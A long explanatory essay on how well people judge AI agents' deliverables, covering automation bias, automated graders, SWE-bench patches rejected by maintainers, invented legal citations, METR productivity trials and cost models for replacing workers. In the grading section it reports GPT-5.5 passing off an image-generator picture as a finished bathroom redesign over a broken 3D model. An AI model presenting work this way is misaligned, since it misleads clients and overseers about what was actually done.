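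The two errors may need opposite remedies. Labeling a report as AI-written could warn a reader not to rely on its polish, but it could also lead a reader with automation bias to trust the report more.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as understanding or intention, to something that isn't human. Askitas gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that drew strong emotional reactions from people by reflecting their own statements back to them. Attributing such qualities to a program is different from trusting its work. A person can feel understood by a chatbot without trusting it to prepare accounts, and can trust a calculator without thinking that it understands anything.

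In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, people who rated a translation more highly also tended to see the system as more intelligent, and those who saw it as more intelligent tended to credit it with more human-like abilities to understand and plan. The interface was only text, with no face, voice or character name. The researchers measured these opinions at the same time, so the results can't show which opinion led to which.

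### When people trust AI too little

People sometimes disapprove of work because AI was involved. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could give up their own tokens to reduce the earnings of someone who had used a language model. They also rated that person on words such as "lazy" and "competent". In an example from the instructions, the user had solved all five tasks correctly, so any penalty would have been for using the model rather than for making mistakes. But the experiment measured attitudes to the worker, and a client might dislike the worker's methods and still trust the report.

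Workers seem to expect disapproval for using AI. Askitas cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. If they don't disclose it, the client receives a polished report with no sign that a model wrote it, and has every reason to judge it as a person's work.

Some people reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that, in a logic experiment with 249 people, those who did so relied too little on an AI system. But self-confidence can also be useful. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were confident in their own skills reported more critical thinking, while those who trusted AI more reported less. The survey didn't test whether the confident workers were any better at finding errors.

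Some experienced users clearly learn where AI fails, as Epoch AI's staff did with basic charts after testing models on their own work. But most users don't get such clear feedback. The coffee-machine company might learn that its growth rate was wrong only after a year of poor sales, and might then blame the economy.

Familiarity with AI or the subject doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misjudgment. In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, AI users who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (correlation about 0.2). In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers on it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a set of experiments with 2,691 people, using AI made participants worse at judging how much time it saves.

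Honest expressions of doubt are more promising. Steyvers and colleagues looked at the cases in their second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer that the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on selected responses, since no participant saw wording that matched every time.

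Even so, the participants' own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning helps only if the reader can act on it. The coffee-machine company could look up a growth rate marked as doubtful in the report, but these participants had little except their own knowledge to check the model's answers against.

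### Do these results apply to agents in 2026?

Most of these experiments used models that are now two or more generations old, so the amount of overconfidence they found is a poor guide to how overconfident people are today. GPT-4o solved about 68% of the logic problems in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. A current model would probably solve nearly all of them, and a user who guessed a score of 17 out of 20 would then be guessing too low. People would seem better at judging AI even if they had learned nothing. The ranking of models by Vafa and colleagues is out of date for the same reason, though models still have uneven abilities.

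The difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones is more likely to persist, because it depends on what readers know and what they can learn from the text. In the recent translation experiment, from August 2026, readers still didn't notice differences in difficult texts. But that experiment used short passages, and none of these experiments asked people to judge a ten-page report from an agent. Errors in a long report may be harder to find, and its length may make it seem more credible. On the other hand, a client can open the source files, rerun the calculations or ask the agent how it got a number, which most participants could not do. Newer models are also better at estimating their own chances of success, so the doubts they express could be more useful than those of GPT-3.5, if they appear in the report.

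The look of an agent's work has become a less reliable guide to its quality. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, in 2025, a client who accepted only neat work would have avoided most of the bad deliverables. By July 2026, the failures were harder to see.

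## Can checking catch the faults?

Checking a deliverable means comparing it with evidence such as the source files, the client's brief or the results of running a program, rather than judging it by its appearance. A glance at the trade table would show the coffee-machine company that growth was 2%, not 12%. But someone has to do the checking, and it is tempting to give that job to another model.

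### An automated grader for freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader for the Remote Labor Index. The grader was an agent that opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned it on four older models. People had accepted 3.3% of those models' work, so they set the grader's threshold to accept about 3%. In July 2026 the researchers reported how the same grader did on two newer models.

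| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated grader | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | At least 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | At least 25 |

The project counts assume that the grader judged all 240 projects, and the last column assumes that it approved everything people approved. Even then, most of the projects it approved were unacceptable.

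The grader may still have rejected most of the bad work. People rejected 225 of GPT-5.5's projects, and in the best case the grader wrongly approved only 28 of those, or 12%. Even then, the wrong approvals outnumber the right ones, because only 15 projects were acceptable. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even if the test is quite accurate.

The grader also ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. A developer could use the grader to tell which of two models is better, but not how much of their work a client would accept.

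The Center for AI Safety thinks the grader failed because grading these projects takes the same skills as doing them. In one project, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface textures. To discover this, a grader had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and an agent that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

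### Grading documents and research proposals

Human experts grading GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. OpenAI still calls the grader "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". Agreement is also a weak measure of whether a grader finds errors, because a grader and an expert can pick the same winner when both like its layout and neither has opened the trade table. Automated graders can err in either direction. One was far more generous than the examiners in the Polish procurement exam, and another was much harsher than the experts in the Colombian legal test.

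Checking a research proposal takes judgement, because nobody can look up whether it is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models have that judgement in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, with all scores from researchers who said they were strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

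The best model, Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test had so few pairs that each score could be off by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though its lower score may just be bad luck on such a small test.

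The comparison favours people somewhat, because the test includes only pairs on which researchers had clear opinions. The researchers agreed on 53% of preferences before their discussions, and they sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor Fable 5 had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

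Models do better when they can try their ideas out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. *TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills, but feedback is probably part of the reason their results differ. In *TasteVal* the model gets back a poor result when it tries a poor idea, while in *TASTE* it has only the text of the proposals.

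### What software tests miss

Programmers get quick feedback from tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and uses tests to determine whether the model's patch (its change to the code) solves the problem.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the test results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide which patches go into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate became a score of 50%.

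Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests on average, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The code was hard to read, too long or out of line with the project's standards.
- The patch solved the reported problem but broke something else.
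- The patch did not solve the problem.

A test covers only the behaviour its author thought of, so a patch can pass every test and still break something. Ordinary tests also can't show whether the next programmer will understand the code. Similarly, a spreadsheet check could confirm that the regional sales in the coffee-machine report add up to the national total, but it would not detect a growth rate copied from the wrong row.

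Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. This was rare in METR's small check, where only one of 27 problems had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

The maintainers' high rejection rate doesn't mean half of the patches were useless. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

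The patches were also small, since the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, from August 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The later study is more reliable because it used blind reviews by outside maintainers and covered 95 tasks, but it provides less evidence about large deliverables, which probably leave more room for faults that tests don't cover.

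### Faults that reached courts and clients

Some faults get past professionals who are responsible for finding them. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 legal cases involving such material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Even a warning doesn't always help. In June 2026 Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group had submitted fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

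Consultancies have had similar failures. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. The following June, Hale (2026) described a case at KPMG, another of the largest firms, in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*.

These incidents prove that such failures happen, but not how often. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers wrote with AI and got right. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

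Charlotin's quarterly count has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Lawyers also seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If so, the share of AI-assisted filings with fake citations has probably fallen faster than the count. But the count may overstate the fall, because judges may have stopped remarking on every case and Charlotin may still add some from recent months.

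A systematic audit is better evidence of how often such errors occur. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that models had invented at least 146,932 references in papers from 2025. That is about one in 750 of all the references checked, and the share for 2025 alone must be higher because the audit also covered earlier years. Journals and the websites that host unpublished papers caught only a fraction of the invented references, although whether a paper exists is one of the easiest things to check.

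### What helps?

In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety had a second agent act as a critic and send work back for changes. The Center reports that this improves results but has not published scores with and without the critic, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The critic clearly misses a lot. It was in use when GPT-5.5 delivered the fake bathroom picture, so either it approved the picture or the budget ran out first. People rejected almost 94% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and the critic had probably approved many of them, because the Center set the budget to limit how many projects would use it up. An agent that can't operate the software well enough to grade a project won't be much better at criticising it.

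Links to sources make claims easier to check, but they don't make them true. If the coffee-machine report linked its growth rate to the exact row of the trade table, a reader could find the mistake in seconds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better. In the Colombian legal test, a wrong citation usually led to a real rule that did not support the claim, so readers have to open the source and read the passage.

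Specialist software can do part of this work. The nonprofit Free Law Project has a free tool that finds the court case a citation refers to, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. This software catches invented cases, but it can't tell whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks recommends a careful read to check that. Commercial databases called citators flag rulings that later courts have overturned. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice that a brief has left out a strong argument.

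When there is too much to check, a manager can check a random sample, but this is a poor way to find one particular mistake. If the coffee-machine report has 60 figures and one is wrong, checking 10 at random gives the manager a one in six chance of finding it. The manager would do better to start with the figures the recommendation depends on, such as the growth rate.

Random samples are more useful for estimating how often a model goes wrong. If p is the share of reports with a serious fault, the chance that n randomly chosen reports contain none is

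(1 − p)^n

Suppose a manager checks 30 reports thoroughly and finds no serious faults. If 10% of all reports had a serious fault, the chance of this result would be about 4%, so the true share is probably below 10%. But a manager who reads the reports without opening their sources could find nothing wrong in all 30 even if many were faulty. A new model or a different kind of assignment would also require a new sample.

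### Does checking get harder as models improve?

The automated grader for freelance projects provides some of the best evidence that newer models' failures are harder to catch. It accepted only about 3% of the older models' work, so it can't have wrongly accepted much more than 3% of their failures. With the same threshold, it wrongly accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures and 11% of Opus 4.8's. The grader was likely to do somewhat worse on newer models because the researchers had tuned it on the older ones, but the bathroom picture shows that a newer model's failure can look much better than a corrupt file or a half-finished video.

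METR found a similar change between two of Anthropic's models. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's rejected patches now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The tests therefore caught less of its unacceptable work, even though the faults were less serious. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on code quality. Over the whole period, scores on tests rose about ten percentage points a year faster than scores with maintainers, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference mostly disappears when only the leading models are counted.

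In law, as models and lookup tools improve, the errors that remain may be harder to find. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on rulings that courts had set aside. The cases they cited were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

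On the other hand, a better model makes fewer mistakes, so there is less to catch. If f is the share of deliverables that are faulty and d is the share of those that a check catches, the share that are faulty but pass the check is

f × (1 − d)

On the Remote Labor Index, 94% of GPT-5.5's deliverables were faulty. The automated grader would have caught at most 88% of those, so at least 12% of all its deliverables were faulty but would have passed. Fable 5.2 has a much lower fault rate, about 59%. If the grader still caught 88% of the faulty deliverables, only 7% of all deliverables would be faulty and pass. But if Fable 5.2's faults were subtler and the grader caught fewer than about 80% of them, more faulty work would pass than with GPT-5.5, even though Fable 5.2 is much better.

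Checks could also catch a larger share of faults, because the models that do the checking are improving. OpenAI says that flaws in coding tests have recently become easier to find. Agents have become much better at operating software since the Center for AI Safety tested its grader, and a newer agent might well open the 3D project and discover the fake picture. Better models should help most where they can compare the work with something definite, such as a source table or a database of court cases.

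We have less reason to expect such progress where checking requires judgement. The newer models that Wang tested on *TASTE* were no better than Fable 5 at choosing between research proposals, although they are stronger at most other work. In the coffee-machine case, a better automated grader would probably detect that the report contradicts the trade table on growth, but it might be no better at judging whether 2% growth is a good enough reason to stay out of the market.

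## Do the tools help workers as much as workers believe?

Workers who use AI generally think it saves them time, and in many experiments it has. But in a METR study in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them slower. Newer tools probably do speed up the same kind of work, though there is no reliable figure for how much. Even when a worker does save time, the employer may not gain financially if someone else has to check or redo the work.

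### Early experiments with writing, customer support and consulting

In early 2023, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang) tested how ChatGPT affected the work of 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each person completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a short report. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work blind.

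The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Access to ChatGPT cut that by 11 minutes, or about 40%, and raised quality by 18%. People who had done badly on the first task improved most, while those who had done well kept their high grades and finished sooner.

The participants added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of those with access reported submitting its first answer unedited, and those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text. Longer editing didn't lead to higher grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no better than its raw output. The tasks also didn't require precise facts, and Noy and Zhang point out that having to check facts would reduce the time saved in real work. A market analyst who had to spend 11 minutes comparing figures with their sources would save no time.

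In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents on the job. The agents gained access to an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

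Weaker workers also seem to follow AI's advice more often. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. That makes sense if the suggestions are better than what a novice would write but no better than what an expert would.

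### The jagged frontier

An experiment with management consultants showed that the same tool can improve one piece of work and damage another. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the study, which Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues first released in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

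One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case that the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but remarks in the interview notes showed that this answer was wrong. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly and missed the remarks.

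| Group | Correct answers on the strategy case |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and the overview of prompts | 60% |

This study introduced the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary of what AI can do. A single project can include tasks on both sides of it. The consultants had no obvious way to tell which side a task was on, and many relied on GPT-4 and reached the wrong conclusion. The overview of prompts may have made people rely on it more, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

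We can't use the strategy case to estimate how often consultants meet such tasks, because the researchers designed it so that the model would fail. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well pick out the remarks in the interviews. But a better model, though it can do more tasks, may still fail at some that look no harder, and users then have to learn again which ones those are.

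### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The consultants and the writers worked on tasks that researchers had set. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) studied experts doing their own work. They recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

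The trial ran as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers used the equivalent of a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
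4. The developer recorded their screen, submitted the code for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average, for $150 an hour. The researchers had fixed the tasks in advance, so a developer couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into several. They measured the effect of AI as

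S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S therefore means that AI made the work faster. The researchers also adjusted for task difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts. Without that adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been larger, at 34%.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
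|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers' estimate after the trial implies about 1 hour and 36 minutes with it. The measured result implies about 2 hours and 23 minutes.

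In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle a little more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. A new employee on an unfamiliar project might have benefited from the same tools.

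Inexperience with Cursor and overuse of AI, two explanations that critics might prefer, don't fit the evidence so well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Those who thought the experiment had led them to overuse AI were slowed down about as much as the others.

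The 19% slowdown is a very imprecise estimate. The study had only 16 developers, its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and a different group on different projects could easily have had another result. The gap between what the developers believed about AI's effect and what was measured is more striking, because they were experts working on familiar projects and they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (correlations of about 0.6).

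A developer does each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. Some also found working with AI less effortful, and easier work may feel faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

### The evidence from 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer AI tools. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that AI now appeared to cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in completion time ran from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

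METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

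For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't change the rest. The total time falls from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If the developer leaves out of the experiment two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the other eight falls from 16 hours to 14, or by only 12.5%.

The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI helps them, but they could be wrong, as the first group was. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the first task took. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

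A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

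That is a large difference between two models from the same company. But the pilot had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much either model saves compared with working by hand. The script's running time is also unusually easy to measure. Each participant could see at once whether a change had helped, which an analyst writing a market report can't do.

### Speed, value and the amount of code

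Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions.

Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. Measured by speed, this saves nearly a week, but without AI the researcher might never have built the dashboard, because it wasn't important enough to the project to justify a week's work.

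Most jobs also include work that AI doesn't speed up. If a share c of someone's time goes into work that AI makes k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/k)

When a tool speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall gain. This is known as Amdahl's law. If AI triples the speed of tasks that take up half of an analyst's time, the analyst becomes 1.5 times as fast overall. Even if those tasks took no time at all, the analyst would only be twice as fast.

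There are good reasons to think that the answers in METR's survey are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. It could see public results of the work in two of those cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. (They could also have been too cautious for the same reason.)

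Respondents estimated their gain in value for March 2025, a year earlier, at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was under way then, and it found that developers were slower with AI. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and more kinds of work, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with the more recent estimates too.

Records of AI use have similar problems, although they seem more objective. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent. The author believes that the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People don't use an agent for everything they do, and they may give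 it tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

Counting output can be even more misleading. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that code was still as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

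That assumption would have failed in the 2025 trial. For tasks of the same forecast length, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish. A manager who counted lines would have mistaken this for a big improvement.

### What happens after the worker hands it over

In surveys, ordinary workers report more modest benefits than programmers do. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,106 employed American adults in July about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and reading work documents. Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases where AI did part of a task and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of it. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before, though Epoch AI notes that some workers may have been doing more of a task or doing it better.

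Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. This could mean most of the output was good, or that people didn't check it closely. A worker who changed a few words in the coffee-machine report but left the 12% on page six would have made only a minor edit. Epoch found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

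Twenty per cent of the workers said AI now did at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. That colleague or contractor no longer looks at the material, so someone else may have to catch what they would have noticed.

Some employees say that AI-generated work from colleagues wastes their time. In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University used the term "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Recipients estimated that they lost almost two hours to each case on average.

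The survey shows that many people recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence of how much time workslop wastes. The recipients decided what counted as workslop, and they may have blamed AI for bad work that a colleague had written alone. They also estimated the lost time from memory, and the METR trial gives us little reason to trust such estimates. The survey didn't compare the lost time with how much bad reports wasted before ChatGPT. BetterUp also sells services to employers who want their staff to work better.

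Records from software teams offer some evidence that work moves from the author to the reviewer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

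These figures don't prove that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. If reviews took up 5% of a team's time, doubling that would take up only another 5%. There was also no control group, so other changes at these companies may have contributed. But a study that measured only the people writing the code would have missed the extra reviews and bugs.

The effect on a whole team can be written as

net saving = s − v − q × w

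where s is the time the author saves, v is the extra time others spend checking, q is the chance that the work needs to be redone, and w is the time that takes. Suppose AI saves a junior analyst five hours on a market analysis. A manager spends an extra hour checking it, and one report in five has a fault that takes the team ten hours to repair. The net saving is 5 − 1 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. The analyst sees a saving of five hours and is right about their own time. If the fault rate rose to two in five, the team would save nothing.

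Checking can also limit how much the team produces. If the analysts used to write five reports a week and can now write ten, but the manager has time to check only six, the firm can deliver six checked reports. That is a 20% increase, even though the analysts are twice as fast. The other four drafts wait or go out unchecked.

Even when the tools do save time, the benefit to the firm depends on how that time is used. An analyst who finishes two hours early might take on another client's report, improve the current one or go home. Only the extra report would clearly bring in more money, and only if a client wants it. The firm could also reduce its wage bill, but it can't easily cut one analyst's job by 5%. Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune, argues that productivity gains from any technology require organisational changes, other investments and training. In this example, the firm might train a second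 person to check reports before buying more AI for the people who write them.

This helps to explain why so few firms report that AI has affected their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had not grown. The figure is self-reported, and a firm can't easily separate the effect of AI from that of a new product or a good year. The effects that companies reported could also be very small.

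AI may save time even if profits don't rise. If every consultancy can prepare the coffee-machine company's market analysis in half the time, they may compete by lowering their prices. The coffee-machine company would then get most of the benefit, and the consultancies' profits might hardly change.

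## When is it worth replacing a person with a model that sometimes fails?

A model that fails three times in ten can save money if someone catches its failures cheaply. A model that fails once in fifty can lose money if nobody notices and each failure is expensive. For any particular job, the answer depends on six quantities:

- H, the cost of having a person do the job
- a, the cost of running the model
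- c, the cost of checking its work
- p, the chance that the work is good enough
- u, the share of failures that go unnoticed
- L, the loss from each unnoticed failure

When the check catches a failure, a person does the job from scratch for H. When it doesn't, the firm loses L. The expected cost of using the model is therefore

a + c + (1 − p) × [(1 − u) × H + u × L]

and replacing the person pays if this is less than H.

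### A $400 job

Suppose a consultancy pays an analyst $400 to write a short market analysis. A model costs $5, checking its report costs $80, and 70% of its reports are good enough. If the check catches every failure, the expected cost is 5 + 80 + 0.3 × 400 = $205, about half the cost of the analyst. If a fifth of the failures slip through and each costs $5,000, the expected cost is

5 + 80 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 5,000) = $481

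A manager who wrongly believes that the check catches every failure expects to save $195 a job but actually loses $81. The manager may not discover the mistake from the firm's accounts. Over 100 jobs, the manager spends $8,500 on the model and the checks and $9,600 on redoing the 24 failures that someone caught, a total of $18,100, compared with $40,000 for analysts. The other six failures cost $30,000, but that loss may appear a year later in another budget, perhaps without anyone tracing it to a report.

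With these figures, the model breaks even when about 14% of failures go unnoticed. It would need to succeed only 21% of the time to be worth using if every failure were noticed, but 76% of the time if 20% of failures went unnoticed. The size of the loss from an unnoticed failure matters just as much. The coffee-machine company could easily lose $100,000 if it entered a market because of a wrong growth rate, and with a loss that large the model would have to succeed more than 98% of the time.

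Cheaper models hardly change this. If the model were free, the expected cost would fall from $481 to $476, whereas halving the share of unnoticed failures would lower it to $343. Lower prices can help indirectly if the firm spends the savings on a second attempt or on another agent that checks the first. Running costs can also be higher, since agents on the Remote Labor Index could spend up to $150 on a project.

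### What GDPval's reviewers could save

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The average task took $361 worth of a professional's time at median American wages. An expert took 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's work. The researchers used each model's win rate as its chance of success and assumed that reviewers caught every failure, so u was zero.

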